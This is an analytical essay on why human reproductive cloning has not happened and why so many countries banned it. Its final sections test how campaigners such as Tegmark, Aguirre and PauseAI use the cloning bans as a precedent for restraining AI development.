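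Greely argued that the people one would expect to try cloning a child still existed. They included grieving parents, young scientists who hoped to be hailed as new Galileos, and more billionaires than before, some of them openly seeking immortality. He wanted to believe the public had learned that a clone is not a copy of a person, but he doubted it. He also wondered whether gene editing had made cloning seem old-fashioned, since editing offers parents an improved child instead of a duplicate. He ended by inviting readers to send him explanations.

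Greely did not think the law could explain why the announcements of the early 2000s gave way to silence, because the law had hardly changed in twenty years and most bans came before those announcements. The dates only partly support him. Britain, Australia, South Korea, Canada and France all passed statutes between 2001 and 2004, after Antinori, Zavos and Clonaid had made their plans public, so the silence did follow a wave of new bans. But it also extends to places that never passed a ban, which are the best test of the possible explanations.

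| Explanation | What it predicts where there is no ban | What has happened there |
|---|---|---|
| Law | People try, including some who come from countries with bans | Clonaid and Zavos said they did; nobody has announced an attempt since 2013 |
| Taboo | Respected scientists still refuse, so only outsiders try | Mitalipov's team in Oregon did not try; the people who said they would were outsiders |
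| Danger and inefficiency | Attempts fail, or nobody starts, until the method improves | Zavos reported four failures; no birth has been confirmed |
| Lack of demand | Hardly anyone asks for a clone, so nobody offers one | A few people asked and some offered to pay |

### Law and taboo

Oregon had no cloning statute, so state law did not forbid Mitalipov's team to place its cloned embryos in a womb. The FDA would have objected, but the team never tested this because it wanted stem cells. A ban therefore cannot explain why the team did not try to produce a cloned child, although one might have mattered to a less scrupulous laboratory with the same skills.

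Would-be cloners responded to regulators. Clonaid left the United States after the FDA's inspection. Zavos went abroad although Kentucky, where he had a clinic, had no state cloning law, according to The New Atlantis. His reasons may have included the FDA, publicity or both. Moving took cloners away from experienced colleagues and well-equipped hospitals. A ban in the countries with the best laboratories may therefore make cloning harder elsewhere, even if it doesn't stop a determined person from leaving.

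Taboo better explains who tried to clone a child and who refused. Seed was a physicist and Boisselier a chemist, and the fertility establishment treated Zavos as a publicity seeker. In 2004 scientists urged the British media not to cover his claims without evidence. The public disapproved too. In a 2014 Gallup survey of 1,028 American adults, respondents rated only marital infidelity as less morally acceptable than human cloning.

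This taboo is hard to separate from the law. Zavos complained that some journals had rejected his papers unread, saying they did not publish illegal and unethical attempts at cloning, although his laboratory was probably in a place where cloning was legal. Azim Surani, a Cambridge biologist, accused him of ignoring a "universally-accepted ban". No such ban existed in law, as the failed treaty shows, but Surani spoke as if his profession had one. These reactions are the best evidence that national laws had some effect abroad, but the evidence is weak. Surani gave a medical reason for the ban, that most cloned animal embryos are abnormal, and scientists might have shunned Zavos for that reason alone.

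### Danger and demand

In 2009 Wolf Reik, another Cambridge biologist, saw no reason why human cloning should not work eventually. He expected it to take many attempts, with most of the embryos dying in the womb or being born with abnormalities. The later monkey experiments support his prediction. If women responded like the macaques of 2019, a doctor would need 13 surrogates for each live birth, and most of the surrogates would lose a pregnancy or never become pregnant. Careful doctors would refuse to put women through this, and anyone reckless enough to try would have trouble keeping it secret.

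The danger explanation also fits the cloning of animals. Several companies clone pets and livestock for paying customers, and a champion polo team rides cloned ponies. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* describes a commercial order in which ViaGen, a Texas firm, made 11 embryos from a wild horse's frozen cells and placed them in 11 mares. In most species, only 1 to 3 per cent of cloned embryos still lead to a live birth, according to Liao and colleagues. Customers who accept such losses in horses and dogs would not accept them in children, and medical negligence law would not permit them either.

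The demand for cloned children has always been small, although pet cloning suggests that some people want genetic copies. Zavos told Connor that he had received more than 100 serious enquiries, at a price of $45,000 to $75,000. Clonaid had Hunt's money, and the Center for Public Integrity reported that fifty women had offered to carry its embryos. Most of these figures come from people selling the service, so they are probably too high. Even Zavos thought cloning could help only 3 to 4 per cent of infertile couples. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by using donated eggs or sperm or by testing their embryos.

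Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist in London, thinks the lack of a good reason to clone people is decisive. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?*, he says that cloning a dead child would only make the parents' loss more traumatic, because the clone would clearly be someone else. That is a good argument against cloning, but some people still want to do it. Hunt wanted his son back, and the economist Bryan Caplan has said he would like to raise a clone of himself, partly because identical twins tend to value their bond, according to *Ask LW*, a forum thread on why nobody has cloned a person. One rich customer would be enough to pay for an attempt. Low demand matters mainly because it keeps away investors who might have paid for years of work to make the procedure safer.

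The danger of cloning, reinforced by taboo, is therefore the main reason no cloned child is known to have been born. Before 2013 nobody could have cloned a child. Since then, the few people with the skill have had strong medical reasons to refuse and little to gain by trying. The bans probably helped by driving the least scrupulous people away from good facilities and by strengthening professional opposition. But there is no known case in which a law stopped a competent team that was ready to clone a child, and such a case would be needed to show that the bans were the cause.

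### The gene-edited babies of 2018

Rules and taboo failed to prevent the birth of gene-edited children, which was also forbidden. In late November 2018, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting and changing DNA, to alter human embryos, and that two babies had been born from them. A third was born some months later. Most scientists considered this far too dangerous to try. At the end of 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. Greely thought the sentence might deter other ambitious scientists, or only make them more careful about where they worked.

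He faced much the same disapproval as a cloner would have. The obvious difference was that his embryos came from ordinary fertilisation, so they did not have the faulty tags and placentas that kill most clones, and he needed only a few willing couples to produce a birth. This single case suggests, but does not prove, that law and taboo do not reliably prevent a forbidden act once a small team can do it in secret with a reasonable chance of success, a stage cloning has not yet reached.

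Editing also has a medical purpose that attracts investors. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company trying to show that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Less than eight years after He's experiment caused an outcry, this company was openly pursuing the same goal as He, while no company is openly trying to make a cloned child.

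### Brainless bodies and embryo models

Some recent proposals would use cloning or related methods to make human bodies for spare parts, not to produce a child. In *Ethically Sourced "Spare" Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (2025) consider using stem cells to grow "bodyoids", bodies with organs but no capacity for consciousness or pain. They say human bodyoids raise substantial ethical concerns.

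R3 Bio, a company in Richmond, California, says it wants to replace laboratory animals with "organ sacks" that have no brain. Co-founder Alice Gilman told Mullin (*A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing*, 2026) that the long-term goal was a human version to supply tissues and organs. A week later MIT Technology Review reported that the company had pitched a more ambitious idea, which Futurism's *Meat Space* describes as a complete brainless clone into which an old or sick person could one day have their own brain transplanted. R3 Bio later stated that it does not make the large structures "envisioned in the media" and does not work with live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) points out that this statement leaves open whether the report was accurate.

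Renewal Bio, co-founded by the Israeli scientist Jacob Hanna, plans to use embryo models grown from stem cells to produce youthful tissue, according to MIT Technology Review's *The astonishing embryo models of Jacob Hanna* (2025). Neither company proposes to produce a cloned child, but they offer a use that wealthy people might pay a great deal for, which cloning lacked in 2001. If weak demand has helped prevent human cloning, it may not do so for much longer.

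Legislators wrote the cloning laws with babies in mind, and the laws apply unevenly to embryo models. Israel's ban covers only a "complete" human being, so a model that never develops that far seems to be legal there. No US law determines when an embryo model becomes an embryo, as McKay (2026) observes in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming*. Whether a model is legal therefore depends on the wording of each state's cloning statute, if the state has one.

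California forbids the creation of a human fetus that is "substantially genetically identical" to someone already born. The definition does not mention a brain, so it would probably cover a brainless cloned fetus in a womb, but a lawyer could argue that a set of organs grown from stem cells in a tank is not a fetus at all. Illinois and Missouri forbid placing in a uterus anything that did not come from a fertilised egg, if the aim is a pregnancy that could produce a fetus or a child. That covers embryo models but not artificial wombs. Connecticut's wording looks the broadest. It forbids making a living person's full set of genes develop past the point where an embryo begins to form its three basic layers, even without a womb or a birth.

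A company that wanted to avoid California's definition could move to a state with no cloning law, as Clonaid moved to the Bahamas. The FDA would probably still claim authority over any attempt to use the result in a patient.

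## Which conditions made the cloning bans possible

Governments that could not agree on a treaty still passed similar bans at home. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) compared the rules on cloning in thirty countries. No two countries had identical rules, but none had a law or guideline that permitted reproductive cloning. All twenty-three countries with national statutes prohibited it, although a few did so only by implication or for a limited time.

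Six features of reproductive cloning might explain this agreement. Little money or state power depended on it. People with very different beliefs opposed it, and so did the scientists who understood the technique. Legislators could ban it without banning research or treatment that people wanted. Cloning was slow, physical and hard to hide. A single violation would do limited harm, so a country could tolerate gaps in other countries' laws.

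### Opposition for different reasons

Many Americans disliked the idea of cloning before Dolly. In late 1993, 58 per cent told a Time/CNN poll that cloning was morally wrong, according to CGS's *Detailed Survey Results*. In February 1997, days after Dolly was announced, 89 per cent called cloning humans morally unacceptable in CNN/Time's *America* (1997). Some of the rise may come from the wording, because the earlier question did not mention human beings.

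After that, opinion hardly moved. Jones and Carroll, in *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning*, report that 88 per cent of Americans polled in 1997 said human cloning would be morally wrong. In November 2001, 88 per cent opposed cloning "designed specifically to result in the birth of a human being". Polls in other countries found similar opposition. In a British poll of 1997, 72 per cent wanted human cloning never to be allowed and all research on it stopped, while 4 per cent wanted it allowed as soon as it became possible. In Canada in 1998, 87 per cent rejected the idea that people should be free to clone themselves and raise the child.

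Opponents of cloning objected to it for different reasons. In a Time/CNN poll in February 2001, 34 per cent of Americans who thought cloning a bad idea gave religious belief as their main reason. Another 22 per cent said it interfered with individuality, 22 per cent feared uses such as breeding a superior race or clone armies, and 14 per cent thought the technology dangerous. Most people with no religion also wanted a ban. In an ABC News poll that August, 77 per cent of them thought human cloning should be illegal, compared with 95 per cent of evangelical Protestants.

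Organised groups with different concerns also agreed that reproductive cloning should be banned. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-1050* (2001) lists as witnesses both an official of the Catholic bishops' conference and the president of the biotechnology industry's trade association. The Nation's *Statement in Support of Legislation to Prohibit Cloning*, whose signatories included the left-wing sociologist Stanley Aronowitz, objected to commercial eugenics and to companies patenting human embryos. The President's Council on Bioethics, which unanimously opposed reproductive cloning, listed five kinds of concern besides safety: the child's identity, the manufacture of children, a new eugenics, confused family relations and the effect on society.

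Safety was the only objection that all members of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission shared in 1997, but the public objected mainly on moral grounds. The Pew Research Center's *Public Makes Distinctions on Genetic Research* found in 2002 that Americans opposed scientific experiments on human cloning by 77 to 17 per cent. Of the opponents, 72 per cent said cloning was morally wrong, and only 19 per cent said the science was not yet safe enough but could become so. Experts could therefore recommend a temporary ban on safety grounds, and politicians who supported it could count on voters who would have accepted a permanent one.

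### Who stood to gain

The companies that knew most about cloning did not want to clone people. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, opposed cloning a human being on the day the news about Dolly broke, and said it was the first industry organisation to do so. Its president, Carl Feldbaum, spoke for more than 950 companies, universities and state biotechnology centres when he called reproductive cloning "simply too unsafe technically" in *Testimony of Carl B. Feldbaum Before the Senate Commerce Committee*. Later in 2001, when an American company announced that it had cloned a human embryo, BIO described reproductive cloning as "untested, unsafe and morally repugnant".

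The biotechnology industry's position on a ban depended on what else it would cover. In *Implications of Cloning Technology* (1997), BIO asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to support a longer voluntary moratorium on cloning whole human beings, but also to endorse continued cloning of human cells, genes and proteins. BIO told President Clinton in *Support of Voluntary Moratorium* that such work might lead to treatments including replacement skin, cartilage and bone for people with burns and injuries. The industry fought total bans, and in its *Letter to Iowa Gov. Tom Vilsack opposing Senate Bill 2118* (2002), BIO objected that the state's bill would make felons of researchers who used nuclear transfer for therapy.

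Companies expected to make money from cloning animals, which these bans did not affect. A briefing in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council, written after Japanese scientists cloned calves from an adult cow, says the driving force behind the technology was the wish for cows that produced human medicines in their milk. Even that business was uncertain. Karpf, a media scholar who studied old issues of *Wired*, describes an animal-cloning firm called Infigen whose largest source of income appears to have been patent lawsuits. It closed soon after losing a patent dispute in 2003.

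The market for cloned children was tiny compared with medical research. If all of Zavos's first hundred enquirers had paid his highest price of $75,000, he would have taken $7.5 million, whereas California's voters committed $3 billion to stem cell research in 2004. Demand might have grown, since 5 per cent of American adults, equivalent to about ten million people, said in a 2001 Time/CNN poll that they would clone themselves if they had the chance. But respondents did not have to act on their answers, and no industry campaigned on their behalf.

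The law professor Daar points out that many members of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, who treat infertility, could have profited from offering cloning. Yet the society's ethics committee rejected it in 2000, at least while its safety was uncertain, the ethical questions needed more study and infertile couples had other ways to conceive. The same doctors already had a growing business providing those other treatments.

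Governments had no use for cloned people either. A clone of an army's best soldier would take about eighteen years to grow up and might not want to fight. A state that banned reproductive cloning gave up no military or economic advantage to states that allowed it.

### The scientists' position

Scientists condemned reproductive cloning early and repeatedly. Wilmut called cloning human beings "ethically unacceptable", and his employer, the Roslin Institute, advised against it. Times Higher Education's *Yes, it's OK to clone* adds that the World Medical Association asked doctors to boycott such experiments. In June 2001, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, called for an international moratorium, according to The Scientist's *Royal Society calls for moratorium on human reproductive cloning*. Richard Gardner, who chaired the society's working group, complained that groups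 promising to clone people had received a lot of unchallenged publicity. He said responsible scientists should not ignore the public's "well-founded opposition".

Scientists' opposition to reproductive cloning made it easier for legislators to act. A minister who proposed a ban could cite the inventor of the technique, while people like Seed and Zavos spoke for the other side. But scientists gave up very little by opposing reproductive cloning, because hardly any of them wanted to do it. They also had a reason to speak out, since a scandal over a cloned baby could have brought restrictions on research that they did want to do. Most scientific bodies that took a position on research cloning wanted it to remain legal. Scientists' support for the bans on reproductive cloning therefore does not show that they will readily support a ban on their own main line of work.

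### The minority who defended reproductive cloning

Some lawyers and philosophers argued that the consensus was mistaken. Robertson, in *Why Human Reproductive Cloning Should Not in All Cases be Prohibited*, thought frightening images had shaped the debate, such as that of an entrepreneur who secretly collects DNA from Michael Jordan or Madonna, makes a cloned embryo and sells it to the highest bidder. The British philosopher Harris, in *Clones, Genes, and Reproductive Autonomy*, defended cloning as part of people's freedom to decide how to have children.

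Daar considered the bans under two moral theories. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences, and Daar expected the benefits of cloning to outweigh its harms if it became safe and effective. Deontologists think an act can also be right or wrong for other reasons. Daar suggested that they might recognize a duty to learn more about how human life is created, but such a duty would not normally justify dangerous experiments on children. Daar was also one of the legal scholars who thought a ban would be unconstitutional, at least once cloning became safe.

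Other defenders gave medical reasons. If both members of a couple carry one copy of the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, which is usually fatal in childhood, a child they conceive has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two copies and becoming ill. A clone of either parent would have only one copy and would not get the disease. The New Atlantis replied that such couples already have other options, though it objects morally to one of them, embryo testing. The bioethicist Gregory Pence imagined a couple cloning a healthy 90-year-old grandfather to give their child a long life. The New Atlantis replied that the grandfather's genes might have suited the conditions he lived in but not those his clone would live in, and that cells from old people have had longer to accumulate mutations.

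Philosophers also have a reply, known as the non-identity problem, to the claim that cloning would harm the child. That particular child could not have been born any other way, so it is hard to say that cloning made the child worse off unless its life were so bad that it would have been better not to exist. This reply does not address the objection that cloning would harm the surrogate mothers.

More provocatively, some critics compared the bans to racism. Karpf quotes a 1997 essay in which Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that outlawing clones was discrimination based on a genetic trait, that of having the same DNA as someone already alive. Kerry Macintosh, an American law professor, argued in the 2005 book *Illegal Beings* that anti-cloning laws brand people born through cloning as unworthy of existence, and are unconstitutional for the same reasons as racial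 segregation. A *Book review* (2007) in the *Human Rights Law Review* called the attempt original but seriously questioned whether it could work in practice. One difficulty is that if a ban succeeds, no one is born through cloning who could suffer the discrimination.

Daar and Macintosh both accepted that the danger of cloning was a legitimate concern. They mostly addressed what the law should say once cloning became safe, so they gave legislators little reason to vote against a temporary ban.

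### What kind of act a legislature had to forbid

A ban on reproductive cloning alone did not interfere with anything that industry or patients wanted. Greece's 2002 law, for example, prohibits human reproduction by cloning, and its official explanation says that only reproductive cloning is banned and that research cloning could therefore be considered allowed. However, being able to separate the two in law was not enough to get a ban passed. Members of the US Congress could have forbidden implantation alone, but those who opposed research cloning refused to.

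It is less clear that legislators acted because cloning was slow and hard to hide. Anyone who tried it would need human eggs, a laboratory, several surrogate mothers and nine months. In 1998 *Wired* published a story in which university biologists secretly clone a child. Karpf explains that this was implausible because the whole team would have had to deceive the university's ethics board, falsify its annual reports and risk being fired for an experiment that would probably fail. But fewer people watch private clinics. The President's Council on Bioethics thought a ban on implantation would be almost impossible to enforce, and He Jiankui later kept the pregnancies with his gene-edited embryos secret. In a Fox News poll of American voters in February 2002, 56 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that someone had already secretly cloned a human, and only 7 per cent thought reproductive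 cloning was acceptable. People evidently supported a ban even though they doubted that anyone would catch the offenders.

Legislators could manage with incomplete coverage because a single violation would do limited harm, though this gave them no reason to pass a ban. A cloned baby could suffer badly, and so could the woman who carried it, but the harm would not spread to other countries. Myhrvold thought the worst realistic outcome was that rich people with big egos would clone themselves, and asked, "So what?" Pattinson and Caulfield found no national statute on cloning in seven of the thirty countries they studied. They note that reproductive cloning is usually legal where the rules do not mention it, but they expected governments to respond quickly if anyone tried it, an approach that is safe only if the first case is not a disaster.

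Some people thought the danger was greater. Daar cites a proposal by the lawyer George Annas and colleagues for a "Convention of the Preservation of the Human Species", which would have outlawed all efforts to start a pregnancy by cloning. But governments did not act as though the species were at stake. Israel let its ban lapse, and when the UN talks failed, the countries that had wanted a treaty mostly relied on their own laws.

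### Research cloning as a comparison

Reproductive cloning had most of these features at once, so its history alone cannot show which of them mattered. Research cloning is a useful comparison because it used the same technique and the same legislatures considered it in the same years. But patients hoped it would lead to treatments, companies and scientists defended it, and the public was divided. The polls in the CGS collection show how much this division depended on the wording of the questions.

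| Date | What the pollster asked Americans about | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | Human cloning for medical treatments, after hearing arguments for and against | 33 | 63 |
| November 2001 | Cloning to aid medical research that might find treatments, with no birth intended | 54 | 41 |
| November 2001 | Cloning intended to result in a birth | 9 | 88 |
| April 2002 | Therapeutic cloning to produce stem cells, after hearing a list of diseases | 68 | 26 |
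| May 2002 | Cloning human embryos for medical research | 34 | 61 |
| May 2002 | Cloning intended to result in a birth | 8 | 90 |

Changes in question wording made little difference to poll results on reproductive cloning, but support for research cloning doubled when the question mentioned diseases instead of embryos. An advocacy group for research cloning commissioned the poll that found 68 per cent support, and its opponents commissioned others that found majorities on their side. Matthew Nisbet reviewed more than 150 polls on stem cell research and found the public "still uninformed and undecided" (Ohio State University, *As stem cell debate heats up public still uninformed and undecided*).

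The laws differed too, though less sharply. Pattinson and Caulfield found that seventeen of the thirty countries did not permit research cloning and up to thirteen might. There was therefore no general ban, but a narrow majority did prohibit it, so medical promise did not always prevent a ban. The dates of the laws are more revealing. Scientists announced in November 1998 that they had isolated human embryonic stem cells, which gave research cloning a medical purpose. The table below sorts the twenty-three countries with statutes by whether the law that Pattinson and Caulfield list came before or after that announcement. (For Britain, it uses the 2001 Act.)

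| Date of the law | Banned both kinds of cloning | Banned only reproductive cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 1998 | Austria, Denmark, Germany, Iceland, Mexico, Peru, Spain, Sweden | None |
| November 1998 to 2004 | Australia, Canada, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland | Belgium, Britain, Finland, Greece, Israel, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea |

All eight countries in the first row banned both reproductive and research cloning, compared with seven of the fifteen in the second. Some of these classifications are uncertain. For example, Austria and Sweden banned cloning only by implication, and Finland's law may cover research cloning. Britain's 1990 Act would also be an exception in the first row, because it allowed embryo research under licence. The two rows also contain different countries, some of which have always been stricter about embryos. But the pattern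 fits the idea that a total ban is easier to pass before anyone expects to benefit from what it forbids. Changes within countries fit it too. By late 2004 Sweden's government had proposed a law that would explicitly permit research cloning, and Australia legalised it in 2006, but neither country moved to allow reproductive cloning.

Legislators responded to the difference in purpose between the two uses. If they had simply been afraid of nuclear transfer, or of anything called cloning, they would have treated both alike.

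Comparing research cloning with reproductive cloning cannot show whether money or moral agreement mattered more, because the two differed in both. Research cloning also had the support of scientists. These factors probably affected one another, since people who hear about possible cures become more willing to accept the use of embryos. Separating them would require a technique that was profitable but almost universally condemned, or one that divided moral opinion but had no practical use. The closest evidence comes from Germany, Canada, France and Norway, which banned research cloning even though they had scientists capable of using it. Moral opposition can evidently outweigh a hoped-for medical benefit, but it did so only in some countries, while the ban on reproductive cloning passed almost everywhere.

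### Macintosh on copying and gene editing

*Human Cloning: Four Fallacies and Their Legal Consequences* (Macintosh, 2013) argues instead that the bans rest on mistaken intuitions that cloned people would be copies, manufactured objects, impostors or the dead brought back to life. Macintosh traces these ideas to psychological essentialism, the mental shortcut of assuming that a hidden essence makes a thing what it is. If people take genes to be a person's essence, someone with the same genes seems to be the same person.

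Poll results support this only in part. In the Time/CNN poll of February 2001, 90 per cent of Americans considered human cloning a bad idea, but only 10 per cent thought that the clone of a dead person would have the same personality, and 74 per cent thought it would not. Most opponents therefore did not hold the crudest version of the mistake. Macintosh could reply that an intuition may influence people who would reject it if asked directly, and the 44 per cent of opponents who named individuality or misuse as their main reason may have been thinking of copies. But the religious and medical objections do not depend on that mistake. Simple disgust does not seem to explain the opposition either. In a survey described on a BMJ blog, only about a third of participants chose disgust from a list of reactions to human cloning, and even fewer mentioned it before they saw the list.

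Macintosh later compared reproductive cloning with heritable genome editing, which makes changes to the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos that future generations can inherit. Macintosh argues that cloning attracted bans partly because it is asexual and people wrongly associate it with copying, whereas an edited child still has two genetic parents. Cloning also became linked to research that destroys embryos. Gene editing avoided this because scientists had learned to make and edit stem cells without creating embryos. Macintosh therefore predicts fierce opposition to other reproductive techniques that people strongly associate with destroying embryos, such as making eggs and sperm from ordinary cells and discarding most of the resulting embryos.

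This comparison fits the United States better than the rest of the world. Biopolitical Times' *What Rider?* reports that more than forty other countries have banned heritable editing by law. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, dozens of legislatures did so in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Israel banned heritable editing and cloning in the same statute. A ban therefore did not require the association with copying. These legislatures acted before CRISPR made editing practical, when no patients were waiting for it and no company was selling it. The same was true of reproductive cloning when they banned it.

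The United States has no permanent ban on gene editing, but a budget rider that President Obama signed in December 2015 comes close, because it stops the FDA from considering clinical trials with heritably modified embryos. *Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017) criticises Congress for cutting short a national conversation about the science. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the rider, but the full committee restored it with support from both parties. Macintosh accepts that the rider helps explain why there is no permanent ban, and predicts that legislators would not pass one if Congress allowed the FDA to consider editing for serious inherited diseases.

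Daar also contrasts cloning with IVF, which had already worked in humans when people first heard about it. Some had objected earlier. In 1971 the bioethicist Leon Kass called IVF an unethical experiment on the unborn, and others later said much the same of cloning. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in 1978, apparently healthy. *Averting the Clone Age* (Newman 2003) describes how the growing market for IVF led to a rapid expansion of fertility services, even though the early concerns proved partly justified. By 2003, thousands of IVF children were being born each year. Human reproductive cloning produced no healthy children or grateful parents who might have changed people's minds, and parliaments banned it while the only known clones were animals.

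## How the cloning bans are cited in the argument over AI

Campaigners use the cloning bans to answer people who say that nobody can stop a powerful technology. In 1998 Richard Seed, a physicist who promised to clone people, wrote in *Wired* that cloning was inevitable and that if he did not do it, someone else would. The magazine predicted on its February 2001 cover that a human would be cloned within twelve months. Karpf revisited these predictions in 2024 and says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes the same argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Karpf objects that calling a technology inevitable changes the question from whether to build it to when, so its makers never have to explain why anyone should want it.

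Karpf thinks the predictions failed because basic research is slow and expensive, and private investors rarely pay for it until success looks likely. Governments can therefore steer science by choosing what to fund. This argument fits human cloning, which attracted little private money, much better than it fits AI.

### The general case for restraint

In 2022 Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and governance, surveyed technologies that people had delayed, abandoned or never built, although many had thought them inevitable. States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas's examples do not include cloning, but one resembles it. For centuries English investors neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly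 believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The biologist who accused Zavos of ignoring a "universally-accepted ban" on cloning also referred to a law that did not exist.

Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds because they forget the weapons that nobody built. When they do come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked. Human cloning is unusual because it is famous even though nobody has done it. People who cite it often overstate the restraint by counting the years before 2013, when no laboratory could yet have produced a cloned child.

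Maas concluded that the history should make people slightly more optimistic about restraint, but he did not conclude that restraint would be easy or wise for AI. His list cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out technologies that people considered refusing and then built. He also noticed that the refused technologies were often disliked by the public, or had a long and uncertain path to any payoff with nothing profitable to sell along the way. Both were true of reproductive cloning, but Maas thought these features were weaker or missing in AI.

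In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examines whether people were really tempted by the technologies they refused. It draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger: nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. But the benefits would be spread across whole populations, and it is unclear how much any company or government could keep. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

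Cloning may be a weak precedent for AI because it had few customers, even though a clinic could have kept most of what they paid. AI has a large market, and companies can keep the profits. AI Impacts expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

### Whether anyone gave up a valuable technology

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, claims that humanity has already decided not to do certain things. His examples include weapons of mass destruction, weapons in space, industrial damage to the environment, eugenics and "the bioengineering of humans". People did much of this first and restricted it later. States built and used nuclear and chemical weapons, and several practised eugenics. The bioengineering of humans comes closer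 to something refused in advance, since dozens of countries banned heritable gene editing before it was practical, but He Jiankui did it anyway.

Aguirre mentions cloning by name only in a footnote, which says that militaries have chosen not to create armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although this is "probably technologically possible". By March 2025 scientists had cloned human embryos and a few monkeys, but nobody had shown that a cloned human embryo could develop to birth. Aguirre also doesn't name any military that wanted cloned soldiers and gave them up. The example is therefore weak evidence that governments will forgo superintelligence, especially as Aguirre says governments privately regard AGI as a possible military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons.

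The footnote's claim about how restraint would have to come about is better supported. Aguirre says that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record, so the United States and China must each decide against superintelligence for their own reasons. Most countries that banned cloning likewise made the decision themselves.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in October 2025 that "we've stopped a lot of very profitable tech before" and "can do it again". He used human cloning as an example in The World's radio interview *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. He asked the presenter to imagine how much money he could make from a million clones of him with improved DNA, then said that after discussion in the 1970s, scientists and the public had concluded that this was "just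 disgusting". Tegmark said cloning became stigmatised and was "eventually banned", and that there are no clones today.

The claim about profits is the weakest part of this account. If women responded like the macaques in the 2019 experiment, a million clones would require 13 million surrogate mothers. Tegmark also did not say who would buy the children. Karpf points out that even the *Wired* article that predicted a clone within a year described "a market that doesn't quite exist yet".

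Tegmark's dates are also too early. In the 1970s scientists could not clone an adult frog, let alone a mammal. Biologists did pause some research in that decade, but it involved splicing DNA from different organisms. Germany and Britain legislated on cloning in 1990, and most of the other countries with bans acted after Dolly. The United States, where he was speaking, still has no federal ban.

He is right that disapproval generally came before the law. A majority of Americans already called cloning morally wrong in 1993. But the example supports his conclusion that society can stop "very profitable" technology only if cloning would have been very profitable. Otherwise, it shows only that legislators can forbid something that hardly anyone was selling.

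A more careful version appeared that July in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), a Guardian article by the journalist Garrison Lovely. Lovely wrote that nobody has cloned a human being although it has been technically possible for more than a decade, but did not claim that cloning would have been lucrative. In 2013, however, scientists only obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, which does not show that such an embryo could become a healthy child. Lovely also wrote that the only scientist to genetically engineer humans went to prison, but the imprisonment came after the children were born.

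### Whether the UN declaration led countries to legislate

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, cites eight international precedents in *The Feasibility of a Pause*. They include the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, and the UN declaration on human cloning, which is the only one of the eight without a treaty behind it. PauseAI says the declaration called on governments to outlaw human cloning and "led a lot of them to do it", and that almost twenty years later, 60 countries had banned cloning fully or partially. The claim that the declaration led to these bans can be tested against their dates.

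If the declaration had this effect, many of the bans should date from after March 2005. The available counts give conflicting answers.

| Date of the count | Countries with bans | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 23 of 30 studied | Pattinson and Caulfield, counting national statutes |
| Start of 2005 | About 30, give or take 10 | Estimate from known statutes and signatures of the European protocol |
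| November 2007 | More than 50 | Brendan Tobin, United Nations University |
| Around 2010 | "Some five dozen" | Biopolitical Times |
| About 2024 | 60, fully or partially | PauseAI |
| 2024 | More than 30 | Israeli government |

Subtracting one total from another does not give a reliable number of new laws, because the higher totals probably include guidelines and other measures that stricter counts leave out. Taken at face value, PauseAI's total means that between 20 and 40 countries passed bans after the start of 2005. Read the same way, Tobin's figure would imply about twenty new bans in the 32 months after the declaration, or one every seven weeks, while the Israeli figure could mean that there were hardly any.

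The dates of individual laws are better evidence. Germany, Britain, Israel, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Canada and France had all passed their bans before the UN declaration existed. Pincock reports in *Singapore rules on cloning* that Singapore's parliament approved a ban on 2 September 2004. The law left research cloning legal, and six months later Singapore opposed the declaration. The declaration therefore cannot explain the bans in about half of PauseAI's sixty countries, including most of those with the laboratories to attempt cloning.

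Brazil, Portugal and some other countries legislated after the declaration, but the timing alone does not show that it caused their laws, and PauseAI names no country that acted because of it. Some governments that voted for the declaration did not go on to pass a ban. Australia loosened its law the next year. In the United States, Representative Bart Stupak proposed a ban on both kinds of cloning in 2009, with sixty Republicans and two fellow Democrats as co-sponsors, but the House never voted on it, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The European protocol of 1998 is more likely to have prompted national laws, because it bound the states that joined.

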